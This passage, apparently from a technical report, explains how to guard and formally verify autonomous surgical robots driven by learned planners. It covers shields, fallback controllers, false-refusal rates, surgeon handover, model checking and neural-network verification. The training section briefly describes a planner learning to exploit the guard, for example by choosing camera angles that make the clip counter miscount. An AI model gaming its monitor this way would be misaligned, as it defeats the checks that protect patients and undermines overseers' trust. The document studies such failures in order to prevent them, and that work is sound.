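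Position alone may not be enough to judge safety. Cano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. Their shields can limit speed, acceleration and still higher rates of change, and they prove how much memory each limit needs. To limit acceleration, the shield must remember two past positions. Suppose an instrument was at 0 mm and then, a tenth of a second later, at 2 mm, and the next setpoint is 5 mm. Its speed would rise from 20 to 30 mm/s, so the acceleration is:

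`(30 − 20) ÷ 0.1 = 100 mm/s²`

For surgical steps, a shield could act before the planner chooses. SRT-H's planner picks from a fixed list of sentences, so software could remove "cut the duct" while the duct has only two clips and take the best remaining option. That might be "place the third clip", which is right, or "release the gallbladder", which is permitted but unhelpful. Removing the option also hides a warning sign, because a planner that would have chosen to cut has probably miscounted the clips, and the surgeon should know. The software should therefore record the original choice and count it as a refusal. An independent guard still has to check the command afterwards, because this kind of shield runs close to the planner's own code.

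Replacing a command after the planner has chosen it works better for motions than for surgical steps. Slowing the scissors from 20 to 8 mm/s still carries out the step the planner chose, but replacing "cut the duct" with "place the third clip" makes the guard decide which surgical step comes next, and the arm may be holding scissors instead of a clip applier. A guard should replace a step only with a pause or a call to the surgeon.

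A fixed shield must allow for the worst case of anything unknown. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that learns during use. In one example, a train may accelerate only if it could still brake before a fixed point, but its exact response to the controls is unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on that response and tightens them using new measurements, which permits more acceleration. An expert proves in advance that the rule is safe for any correct bounds. New measurements must never cause a state that counted as safe to become unsafe.

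The stretching limit from the previous section could work in the same way. The guard would first assume scarred tissue and make the arm move slowly. If gentle pulls showed that the stiffness was at most 0.8 N/mm, the guard could allow full speed. With the same 3 N limit and 1.5 mm stopping distance, it would react at:

`3 − (0.8 × 1.5) = 1.8 N`

Feng and colleagues' guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the model having the right form. Soft tissue often stiffens as it stretches, so a bound based on gentle pulls could be wrong for a harder pull.

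### Planners that repeat commands or work at the boundary

A refusal doesn't change the camera picture, so the planner will probably propose the same command again. The guard should therefore pause after two or three such refusals, as described earlier. ASTM's 2017 edition similarly treated repeated use of a recovery function in one flight as a possible sign that the untrusted function was not working properly.

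A planner that receives the reason for a refusal could correct itself. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switching. In surgery, the guard might send the planner the message "duct has two clips". This is reasonable as long as information can't flow back from the planner and change the guard's own count.

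Training on refusals is riskier. If developers reward a planner for completing operations while the guard is active, nothing discourages it from proposing early cuts, because the guard blocks them without penalty. Training may also lead the planner, without anyone intending it, to favour camera angles from which the clip counter registers three clips when there are two, because the guard then permits the cut.

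If the planner came to rely on the guard and proposed ten times as many early cuts, ten times as many would get past a guard that misreads a fixed share of them. Developers should therefore penalise refused commands during training. They should also test the planner on a simulator or a model organ, with the guard's refusals recorded but not enforced, to check whether it behaves safely without the guard.

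When the robot is moving at the boundary, control can switch rapidly back and forth between the planner and the backup, which engineers call chattering. Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of safety filters, and Nagarajan and colleagues warn that Simplex systems have to prevent it. Each switch could tug on tissue. One solution is to use two thresholds. For example, the backup might take over when the scissors are 2 mm from a vessel and return control only when they are 4 mm away.

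### The cost of false refusals

A cautious guard will also refuse correct commands. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in the 17 commands of the example is:

`1 − 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.16`

About one procedure in six would include an unnecessary interruption. To bring this down to one procedure in 100, the guard could wrongly refuse only about 1 command in 1,700.

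False refusals far outnumber real errors. In 200 procedures, the planner issues 3,400 commands, of which the guard wrongly refuses 34, and proposes one out-of-order cut. A surgeon who assumed that every refusal was a false alarm would be right 34 times out of 35, but overriding the one correct refusal could result in a cut artery.

The Therac-25 shows how such a ratio can affect operators. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Leveson and Turner quote an operator who had become insensitive to malfunctions because most did not involve patient safety. The messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. When the machine paused treatment, the operator could resume it with a single key, up to five times. The Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment,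 but AECL only reduced the limit from five to three.

A surgical guard should have no equivalent of that key. A surgeon who disagrees with a refusal can take control and make the cut by hand, but should not be able to make the robot carry out the refused command. The screen should name the failed precondition in plain words, such as "two clips on the duct, three required".

Independence adds to the cost. If either of two channels can refuse a command and each wrongly refuses 1%, false refusals affect 29% of procedures:

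`1 − 0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.29`

With three channels, the guard can be set to refuse a command only when at least two of them flag it. If the channels err independently, the false-refusal rate falls to about 3 in 10,000 commands, or 0.5% of procedures. This design needs a third sensor and is slightly more likely to miss a real error. In the common-cause example above, that increase would be small compared with the failures that all the channels share.

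### Handing over to the surgeon

Several rows of the safe-state table end with an action by the surgeon, so the surgeon's reaction is part of the protection, and its reliability needs to be measured like that of any other part. ASTM's 2017 edition required designers to set the monitor's trigger point using a total recovery time that included human response time.

Suppose the guard takes 0.1 seconds to detect a problem, and the surgeon takes 5 seconds to look at the picture, understand it and take the controls. An instrument that kept moving at 8 mm/s would travel:

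`5.1 × 8 ≈ 41 mm`

The robot therefore has to reach a safe state by itself and then hand control to the surgeon. In the earlier example, the artery would touch the tool in half a second, and the surgeon would need about ten times that long to respond.

The animal trial by Yee and colleagues included one such handover, at an easy moment before the policy had begun to act. Test pilots have more practice with difficult handovers. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that has flown for two decades with a human safety pilot as the general backup. However, safety pilots expect to intervene and watch for the need throughout the flight, so a surgeon who turns to other work while the robot places clips is less prepared to take over than they are.

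How well people respond depends on what they can see. During the second Therac-25 overdose, the machine shut down and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed four times and saw the same display each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The operator was following standard procedure and had no other source of information. In other overdoses, the radiation sensors had overloaded and gave low dose readings. Leveson and Turner conclude that operators can't be responsible for checking a machine if they have no way to detect its errors.

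A surgeon taking over needs the raw camera picture, the force on each instrument, the reason for the stop and the guard's clip count. The arms should not move until the surgeon deliberately takes control, and should then start from their current position without a jump.

The manufacturer can measure handovers in simulated operations by stopping the robot without warning. It should record how long each surgeon takes to act and whether the first action is correct. The slowest responses matter more than the average. If one surgeon in 20 needs 15 seconds, the robot must be able to hold the tissue safely for at least that long at every step where it relies on a handover.

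## Proving that the guard does what it should

A mistake in one row of the guard's transition table can permit an early cut even if the rules and the interlock are sound. Tests can find such mistakes only in the situations someone thinks to try. A formal proof covers every situation in a mathematical model of the guard and its surroundings.

The model describes what the guard, the robot and the patient can do. The property is the rule that must hold, such as "the scissors never cut the duct before three clips are on it". The proof also depends on assumptions, for example that "place the first clip" leaves exactly one clip on the duct. If an assumption is false in the operating room, the proof is still mathematically correct but doesn't apply to the operation.

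### Searching the 54 states

Model checking automatically searches every state that a model can reach. It either confirms that a property holds for all possible runs or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property. Manganaris and colleagues contrast this with falsification, which only looks for counterexamples, so failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

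The table for clipping and cutting is small enough to follow by hand. The search starts with no clips, no tool on the right arm and the gallbladder loose. The checker tries every command the table permits there, records each new state, then repeats this from each new state. The first round finds three states, because the robot can grasp the gallbladder, fit the clip applier or fit the scissors. The second round completes the six states with no clips, and the third adds the first state with a clip on the duct. After 19 rounds, the checker has found all 54 states, and following the rest of the 134 permitted transitions adds no more.

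The checker tries every command that could get past the guard, so the result holds even if the planner chooses badly, and a new planner with the same commands needs no new proof.

The rule `G (cutDuct → threeClipsOnDuct)` holds in this model, but the result is nearly circular because the table permits the cut only when the clip count is three, and the model uses the same count for the clips on the duct. A more useful model adds a seventh variable for the clips actually on the duct and treats the original count as only the guard's record. It also adds an event the guard can't prevent, in which a clip slips off before the cut.

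When the guard detects a slip, its recovery row should lower the record by one. If the guard detects every slip, the record always matches the duct. The search still finds 54 states, with 18 extra transitions for the slips, and the rule holds.

### A planted error

Suppose the programmer was thinking of a duct with three clips when writing the recovery row, and wrote "set the record to two" instead of "subtract one". The checker returns this trace:

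| Step | Event | Guard's record | Clips on the duct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grasp the gallbladder | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Fit the clip applier | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Place the first clip | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The clip slips off | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Place the third clip | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | Remove the tool | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | Fit the scissors | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | Cut the duct | 3 | 1 |

Every command in the trace meets its precondition, yet the robot cuts a duct with only one clip on it. The trace omits the trips back for a new clip, which change none of the variables. A tester who tried a slip only after the third clip would have seen the correct result, because three clips minus one leaves two.

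The checker searches in rounds, so no shorter sequence of events leads to a bad cut, which makes the trace easy to read. The fault is visible at step 4, where the record rises as the clip falls off. The engineer corrects the row and runs the search again.

The faulty table would have passed under the original model, which had a single clip count, because the recorded count is three at the moment of the cut. The seven-variable model still counts clips without recording their positions, so it can't detect a replacement clip in the wrong place.

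### Dead ends and rules that never apply

The checker also has to confirm that the table is nonblocking, so that the robot can still finish from every reachable state. Linear temporal logic can't express this, because its formulas describe one sequence of states at a time. The formula `F finished` is too strong, since a planner could grasp and release the gallbladder forever. Computation tree logic, which describes branching futures, has a suitable formula:

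`AG EF finished`

AG means "in every reachable state", and EF means "some continuation eventually leads to". Together they require only that finishing stays possible, even if the planner never finishes.

Suppose the "remove the tool" row covers the clip applier but leaves out the scissors by mistake. The robot can clip and cut the duct, but it can never put the applier back on to clip the artery. The search finds 26 states instead of 54, and none of them is finished. The three-clip rule for the duct still holds.

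The matching rule for the artery holds too, but only because the robot never gets as far as cutting it. Engineers call this a vacuous result. They detect it by having the checker search for an example run that uses each command at least once. If the checker can't find a run in which the robot cuts the artery, the rule about that cut has not been tested.

### Proofs about steps and motion together

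A checker can list 54 states but not every position of an instrument tip. Theorem proving covers all positions at once, because a person and a program build a logical argument that uses symbols in place of particular numbers. The system here is hybrid, meaning it combines a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion between them.

Differential dynamic logic is a notation for such systems. A typical safety statement looks like this:

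`safe → [(control; motion)*] safe`

The brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means "repeated any number of times". The formula means that if the tool starts in a safe place, it is still in one after any number of rounds of control and motion. The proof is by induction. The tool is safe at the start, and if it is safe before a round, it stays safe throughout that round.

Take a tool at distance d from a boundary, with a controller that chooses a new speed u every T seconds. Let the controller choose only speeds that satisfy:

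`u ≤ d ÷ T`

After t seconds, where t is at most T, the remaining distance is:

`d − ut ≥ d − uT ≥ 0`

So the tool never crosses the boundary if it starts anywhere on the safe side, no matter how many times the controller repeats the round. At 1 mm from the boundary, with 18.2 milliseconds between decisions, the speed limit is about 55 mm/s. The argument assumes that the tool reaches its new speed instantly and that the boundary stays still.

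### The skull-base surgery robot

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) applied this kind of proof to an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. Before the operation, the surgeon encloses the working area with flat virtual boundaries. The robot is meant to resist as the tool approaches a boundary and to stop the tool when it gets there.

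The robot's first control rule slowed the tool in every direction near a boundary, even when the surgeon was pulling away from it. Its designers then wrote a rule that reduces only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the boundary. Let v be the tool's velocity, d its distance from the boundary, D the width of the slow zone, and n an arrow of length one pointing to the safe side:

`new v = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n`

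The rule has no effect at the edge of the slow zone, where d equals D, but at the boundary, where d is zero, it removes all motion into the boundary.

Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled a controller that reacts instantly and proved it safe for one boundary in two dimensions. But the real controller can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, so a fast tool could cross the whole slow zone between two decisions. They redesigned the rule to predict the tool's path over that interval and proved the new version safe for one boundary.

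The proof failed when there were several boundaries. The robot corrects the velocity for each boundary in turn, and where two boundaries meet at an acute angle, the correction for one can push the tool through the other. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but were not sure what effect it had in practice.

For example, suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 30 degrees, and the tool moves along the floor into the corner at 10 mm/s. The floor's correction does nothing, because the tool is moving parallel to the floor. The ceiling's correction removes the 5 mm/s of motion into the ceiling. The tool then slides along the ceiling at 8.7 mm/s, which takes it down through the floor at 4.3 mm/s.

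The corrected algorithm multiplies the whole velocity by a single factor between 0 and 1, the smallest that any boundary requires. This changes the tool's speed but not its direction. If a movement ends on the safe side of a flat boundary, a shorter movement in the same direction does too, so slowing the tool for one boundary can't push it through another. In the corner example, the tool stops. The drawback is that a tool heading partly into a boundary also loses speed parallel to the boundary.

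Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the new algorithm safe for any number of flat boundaries, in any position and at any angle, in three dimensions. The central part of the proof has 140 cases, which combine ten ways of computing the resistance, seven kinds of predicted path, and two outcomes when the controller compares the results. The full proof has 156,024 steps. They wrote a script to guide the proof, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes.

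The surgeon in their model can start pushing in any direction at the beginning of each control cycle. A learned planner could replace the surgeon without a new proof, as long as its inputs had the same form. The main attraction of proving a guard is that the proof doesn't require the planner to be predictable.

The model also simplifies the robot. It treats the setting that converts force into speed as a constant, although the real one changes with the force, and it assumes that the surgeon's force changes at a steady rate within each control cycle. It includes the position of the tool's tip but not the shaft or any error in where the boundaries lie. The proof also covers only the algorithm's design, so the code could still contain mistakes.

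### Reachability analysis of a puncture

Proofs like that one need a specialist to guide them. Reachability analysis automates more of the work by computing a region that contains every state the system could reach. The system is safe if that region contains no dangerous state. Otherwise, the danger may be real, or the region may include dangerous states that the system can't reach. The software then has to repeat the calculation in finer detail, and the time needed grows exponentially with the number of refinements.

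Suppose a needle should stop between 8 and 12 mm deep. Its speed is 4.5 to 5.5 mm/s, the robot advances it for 1.95 to 2.05 seconds, and the measurement of its starting depth can be off by 0.2 mm. The greatest and smallest depths are:

`0.2 + (5.5 × 2.05) ≈ 11.5 mm`

`−0.2 + (4.5 × 1.95) ≈ 8.6 mm`

Every possible puncture stops within the limits. If the measurement error grows to 1 mm, the range of puncture depths becomes about 7.8 to 12.3 mm, so the robot may push the needle too deep or not deep enough.

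In *Formal Verification of Plans* (2011), Muradore, Bresolin and colleagues applied this method to automated puncturing. They modelled the task as a hybrid automaton, a state diagram in which each state has its own equations of motion, and used the program Ariadne to check requirements on timing and force. To focus on verification, they left out the details of the robotics and assumed that a lower-level controller made the robot follow linear equations.

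*Verification of Robotic Surgery Tasks by Reachability Analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2014) compared how several such programs performed on the puncturing task. *Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2015) used Ariadne to study how the controller's settings and the measurement error affect safety. Such an analysis is often more useful to an engineer than a yes or no, because it shows how accurate the sensors have to be. *Formal verification of medical CPS* (Geraldes, Geretti and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to laser incision and examined whether the cut would be efficient and effective.

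Puncturing is one short action, and the team modelled it from data gathered before the operation. Clipping is much harder to model with equations because the model would also have to describe how the duct stretches and how the clip grips it.

### Safe-ROS

More recently, *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) verified a separate safety program for a complete robot, a small four-wheeled vehicle that carries out inspections in a nuclear store. The vehicle's navigation software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot programs. The safety program reads the distance sensor and can stop the vehicle, much as the surgical guard can stop the planner.

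The project verified one requirement, that the vehicle must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The model checker had no way to express time limits, so the formula became:

`G (tooClose → F stopped)`

This requires only that the vehicle eventually stops, so a vehicle that hit the obstacle and stopped a minute later would satisfy it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave real-time checks to future work.

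The two facts in the formula are entries in the program's memory. After sending the stop signal, the program adds the entry "stopped" without checking whether the wheels have stopped. The proof therefore has the same weakness as a model that uses the guard's record in place of the actual clips on the duct.

One result may also be vacuous. The part of the verification environment printed in the paper generates "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the full environment doesn't generate it either, the formula holds no matter how the program responds to obstacles.

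A second program passes the navigation software's commands to the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that a stop request replaces any command with zero speed, and that commands otherwise pass through unchanged.

They then tested the vehicle in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. They placed some obstacles away from their mapped positions and moved others while the vehicle was driving. In the laboratory, the vehicle stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. In the simulation, the safety program intervened so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software.

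Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors, and does not establish that the whole system is safe. The safety program shares a computer and a distance sensor with the navigation software, although the finished design calls for separate ones. They also note that stopping may leave the vehicle somewhere hazardous, and that a hardware cut-off could do the safety program's present job.

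### From the model to the machine

The vehicle in Safe-ROS runs a Python program, but the proof covers a Dafny model of that program, and the two may differ. According to the paper, the vehicle moves again once no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model a stop lasts until another message cancels it. Such differences are easy to introduce when a person writes the same logic twice.

One remedy is to generate the program from the verified model. For the surgical guard, the model checker and the robot could both read the transition table from one file, so nobody would have to retype it. Generating code for motion is harder, because a proof may use exact numbers that a computer has to round. CPS-VO's *Safety-Oriented Hybrid Verification for Medical Robotics* describes a research project that set out to investigate how to produce control code directly from a verified model.

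A compiler then translates the program into instructions for the processor, and a fault in the compiler can produce wrong instructions from a correct program. A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output behaves as the original program allows. CompCert, a compiler for C, is the best-known example. A verified compiler can't correct a mistake in the program, so the manufacturer still has to prove that the program matches the model.

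The guard also depends on the software that supplies its data. If one program updates the clip record while another reads it, the guard may receive an old or half-written value. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* describes a proof that rules out this error in the data exchange of a software library for surgical robots.

None of these methods can show that the patient behaves like the model, so the guard has to compare the two during the operation. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives checks for this from a verified hybrid model. One check compares the controller's decision with the decisions the model allows, and another compares the measured motion with the motion the model predicts.

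Suppose a tool is 4 mm from a boundary and moves towards it at 8 mm/s. After 0.1 seconds, the model predicts a distance of 3.2 mm. If the sensors measure 2.7 mm, the tissue has probably moved, and a proof that assumed stationary tissue no longer applies. The guard should then bring the robot to the safe state for that step. The same check works for clips, because the model predicts one more clip after each successful "place clip".

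These checks depend on the sensors. A registration error shifts the predicted and measured distances equally, so the check still passes.

Ulbrich, Schreiter and colleagues divide verification into three phases in *A Concept for Multi-Phase Incremental Formal Verification in Robotic Guided Surgery*. Specialists do the difficult proofs while designing the robot. Just before surgery, a model checker automatically checks the plan against the patient's anatomy, which should take minutes. During surgery, a monitor runs only simple tests. For the surgical guard, the second phase would suit a patient with a branched artery, because the checker could search the new table's 78 states before the robot placed a clip.

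In their example, a robot-held camera has to keep a minimum distance from a vessel. The design-stage proof reduces this to one test, which asks how close the camera will come to the vessel before the next decision. Suppose the minimum is 5 mm, the camera travels 2 mm between decisions, and the vessel is 5 mm ahead and 3 mm to the side. The distances now and at the next decision are:

`√(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 mm`

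`√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 mm`

The test fails while the camera is still far enough away, because the next movement would bring it too close. Ulbrich and colleagues use a failed test to raise an alarm without stopping the operation, but a guard could refuse the movement. Their formula divides by the square of the camera's speed, so a programmer has to handle a stationary camera separately.

### Judging a claim that a guard is "formally verified"

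A manufacturer could truthfully use the phrase "formally verified" after proving one rule about one simplified part. Kouskoulas and colleagues and the Safe-ROS team both put their models online, so outsiders can examine what they proved. A hospital or regulator should ask for the same access, and then for answers to these questions:

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What is the exact property? | The requirement has "immediately" where the formula has "eventually" |
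| Does it concern the patient or the guard's records? | One variable stands for both |
| What can go wrong in the model? | Clips never slip and messages never arrive late |
| Does the model exercise every rule? | The artery rule holds because the robot never reaches the artery |
| Can the robot still finish from every state? | The manufacturer checked only the safety rules |
| Does the checker find a planted error? | Nobody has tried one |
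| Does the proof cover the design, the program or the processor's instructions? | The proof covers a copy that someone rewrote by hand |
| What tests the assumptions during an operation? | The guard never compares its predictions with its sensors |
| Does the proof match the installed version? | The manufacturer has changed a row since the last run |

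## Why large state spaces and learned planners resist verification

The guard's transition table has only 54 states, so it is easy to check every one. Exhaustive search fails for the robot's full range of motion, which has far too many states, and for the learned planner, partly because nobody can specify mathematically what a camera image shows.

### How quickly the states multiply

Each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Ten more facts could raise the number from 54 to 55,296, and thirty could raise it to about 58 billion.

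Positions are worse because each has many values. Suppose the model includes two instruments with seven degrees of freedom each (six for the position and orientation of the tip, and one for the jaws) and records each as one of 100 positions. The number of configurations is:

`100^(2 × 7) = 10²⁸`

A model that divides each of the robot's 14 degrees of freedom into 100 positions has 10²⁸ configurations. A computer that checked a billion configurations every second would need 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹¹ years, to check them all. Using a computer a thousand times faster would save only as much time as removing one and a half degrees of freedom. The model also leaves out speed, force and the tissue.

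### Ways to avoid checking every state

Symbolic model checking uses formulas to handle whole sets of states at once. For example, 40 switches have about 550 billion settings in which an odd number are on. A binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes-or-no questions, describes all of them with 79 questions. The result is as certain as a full search, but the diagram's size can depend heavily on the order of the questions. For multiplication, it grows exponentially whatever the order, which is a serious drawback for equations of motion.

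Abstraction replaces exact values with a few categories, such as "far from the artery", "near" and "touching". If the simplified model includes every move the robot can make, a proof that the model is safe also holds for the robot. But the model usually also includes moves the robot can't make. A slow tool 3 mm from the artery and a fast one at 1 mm both count as "near", so the checker may report a collision that could never happen. The engineer then has to split "near" by speed, which brings back some of the states the abstraction removed. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can faithfully represent a robot's surroundings.

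A compositional proof checks each part separately. Each instrument alone has 10¹⁴ configurations, so the computer above could check both in a little over two days. However, the requirement that the instruments never collide involves both of them. One solution is to prove that each arm stays on its own side of an imaginary plane, but this forbids useful movements when both arms have to work on the same short duct. Engineers have used guarantees of this kind, called contracts, for groups of robots, but according to Manganaris and colleagues, nobody has yet applied them to learned policies at the scale that practical robots need.

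Bounded search looks for violations within a fixed number of steps, so it finds mistakes quickly. The planted error in the guard's recovery row took eight events to cause a bad cut, so a search would have found it only with a limit of at least eight. A bounded search that finds no violation proves that none exists only if the engineer knows that every reachable state lies within the limit. For the 54-state table, 19 steps are enough, but for a robot moving among soft tissue, the engineer usually doesn't know how many steps would be enough.

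Hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, have a more fundamental limit. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a given system can reach a given dangerous state. This is because a continuous quantity can store a whole number of any size, for example by halving each time the count goes up. A hybrid system can therefore imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

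A general tool must therefore accept only restricted kinds of system or sometimes fail to give an answer. A proof may still be possible for one particular system, such as the skull-base robot with its flat boundaries.

### What a verifier proves about a neural network

Engineers can read every number inside a trained network, but no single number stands for "three clips". A verifier therefore treats the network as one large function N and checks its outputs over a region of inputs. The engineer supplies a precondition P, which defines the region, and a property Q, which the output must have. The verifier then searches for a counterexample:

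`an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false`

If no such input exists, the property holds everywhere in the region, including at inputs that nobody has tested.

Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

`y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)`

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that y is at most 2. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the verifier splits the range at zero. On each half, one of the terms is zero, so y is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

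Verifying a larger network may require a split for every neuron that could be either on or off, and each split can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one, but they can't always do so.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, each variable is 0 or 1 and every clause, such as "a or b or not c", must be true. One neuron can detect whether that clause fails:

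`ReLU(c − a − b)`

A ReLU neuron can check whether 0-or-1 inputs satisfy a logical clause such as "a or b or not c". It computes max(0, c − a − b), which equals 1 only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the one case where the clause fails. If a puzzle requires every clause in a list to hold, a network that adds up the failures outputs 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Further neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and they are among the standard hard problems in computing. This result describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

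### What current tools can handle

Developers of verifiers compare them in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. The problems vary widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs the proof has to cover |
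|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole state space, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One picture, with every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of full brightness |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One picture, with between one and all 150,528 pixel values changed |

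Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A very large network can be manageable if only a few pixels may change, while a small one can be hard if the proof has to cover every state. The vision transformers are closest in design to a modern planner, but they are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it involves a tradeoff. One image classifier trained this way in the competition was right on 84% of test pictures, but for only 66% of them could α,β-CROWN prove that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. About 7% of the checks on this network timed out after 1,000 seconds.

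Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly with an AI model writing the code. These counts may be too low, because in most cases the organisers don't know the right answer in advance and can detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

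Planners are far larger than the transformers in the competition. OpenVLA, a general-purpose vision-language-action model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 90,000 times as many as those transformers. Even the compact SmolVLA has about 450 million. Verifying such a network once would also prove something about only a single output. To show that the robot stays safe over time, the engineer has to combine the network with a model of the robot and the tissue, and the errors in both calculations build up from step to step. Manganaris and colleagues found that methods of this kind have succeeded mostly in small simulations of systems such as drones and simplified cars.

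### A cystic duct has no formula

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier couldn't prove that a network recognises the cystic duct, because the proof needs a precondition specifying which images show one. The aircraft network's inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can define "the other aircraft is far away" with a few inequalities. An image is a list of brightness values, and no known set of inequalities picks out every picture of a cystic duct and nothing else. Labelled pictures provide examples but don't define the boundary between images that show the duct and images that don't. If someone found inequalities that did, the robot could use them instead of the network.

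Researchers often prove local robustness instead, showing that the network's answer for one labelled image stays the same under small changes. In the vision transformer problems, every pixel may change by 1/255, which is a single step of brightness on an ordinary screen. Such a proof doesn't cover the next patient, whose duct may lie under fat or at another angle. If the network mislabels the main bile duct as the cystic duct, a robustness proof will show only that it makes the same error on nearly identical images.

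Changes in camera position are closer to what happens in surgery, but the ranges are still tiny. One set of competition problems tests object recognition for indoor robots when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. An endoscope moves much further whenever someone adjusts the view.

Another approach is to generate the images. In one competition problem, a network generates a view of the road from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second network estimates that distance from the image. A verifier can treat the two as one network with five inputs and check that the estimated distance matches the true one. For surgery, the inputs might describe the position of the duct, the lighting and the amount of fat. But the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, and it would be hard to show that these include every inflamed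 or unusual gallbladder.

### Two surgical networks in simulation

Researchers in Verona and Barcelona avoided the problem of image inputs by giving their networks a few numbers instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), they simulated the part of a kidney operation in which an instrument grasps and lifts away the fat over a tumour. The network received the state of the gripper, the positions of the tip and its target, and the distance between them. It chose whether to move half a millimetre forwards or backwards along each axis.

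The team trained one policy with a penalty for leaving a safe workspace or touching an organ, and another without it. They checked both against 11 rules, such as not moving further left at the left-hand limit. For each rule, the verifier divided the relevant inputs into smaller and smaller boxes to calculate the share for which the network chose a forbidden movement. This violation rate averaged 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. Both policies exposed the tumour about equally well.

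The average hides large differences between the rules. With the penalty, the policy satisfied nine of the rules completely, but it broke the rule that protects the spine over 24.4% of the relevant inputs and another over 9.4%. The team describes the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule, which would be true if the robot visited all inputs equally often. If it spends most of its time near the spine, the real probability could be much higher. In 1,000 simulated runs, the policy rarely met the inputs that caused violations, which is reassuring test evidence but not a proof.

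Training on only some of the rules shifted violations to other limits. One policy trained on the first three rules never broke them, but it broke another limit throughout the relevant region.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues used verification to choose among many policies. Their simulated capsule moved through a colon at 3 mm/s and could steer up, down, left or right, or go straight on. The software reduced each camera picture to a grid of 16 brightness values. A bright area usually meant that the wall was close, so four rules forbade steering towards a bright edge of the picture.

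The team kept the 300 best policies from each of two training methods. The constrained method limited total contact with the colon wall during training, while the ordinary one only subtracted a small amount of reward for each contact. Both methods produced policies that reached the end of every simulated colon. Yet verification showed that all 300 ordinary policies broke at least one of the four rules for some input, and only three of the 300 constrained policies satisfied all four.

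Success in the simulated colons had not revealed the problem, which is a strong argument for verification. In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe choice into an unsafe one. The verifier checked every input that each rule covers, so the three policies chosen from 300 were not selected by luck, as some might have been on the basis of a test score.

The rules themselves are fairly narrow. They treat brightness above 0.8 as a nearby wall and below 0.6 as open space, but don't cover values in between. They also don't appear to cover a wall straight ahead, which would brighten the whole image and make going straight dangerous. Corsi and colleagues left fluids, polyps, colon movement and tests on a real robot to later work.

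Both studies used small sets of inputs in simulation, and neither network could distinguish one duct from another. Davide Corsi, who worked on both, has since helped develop a way to attach a small network, which a tool can verify, to a planner that the tool can't verify.

### A small module that makes the final choice

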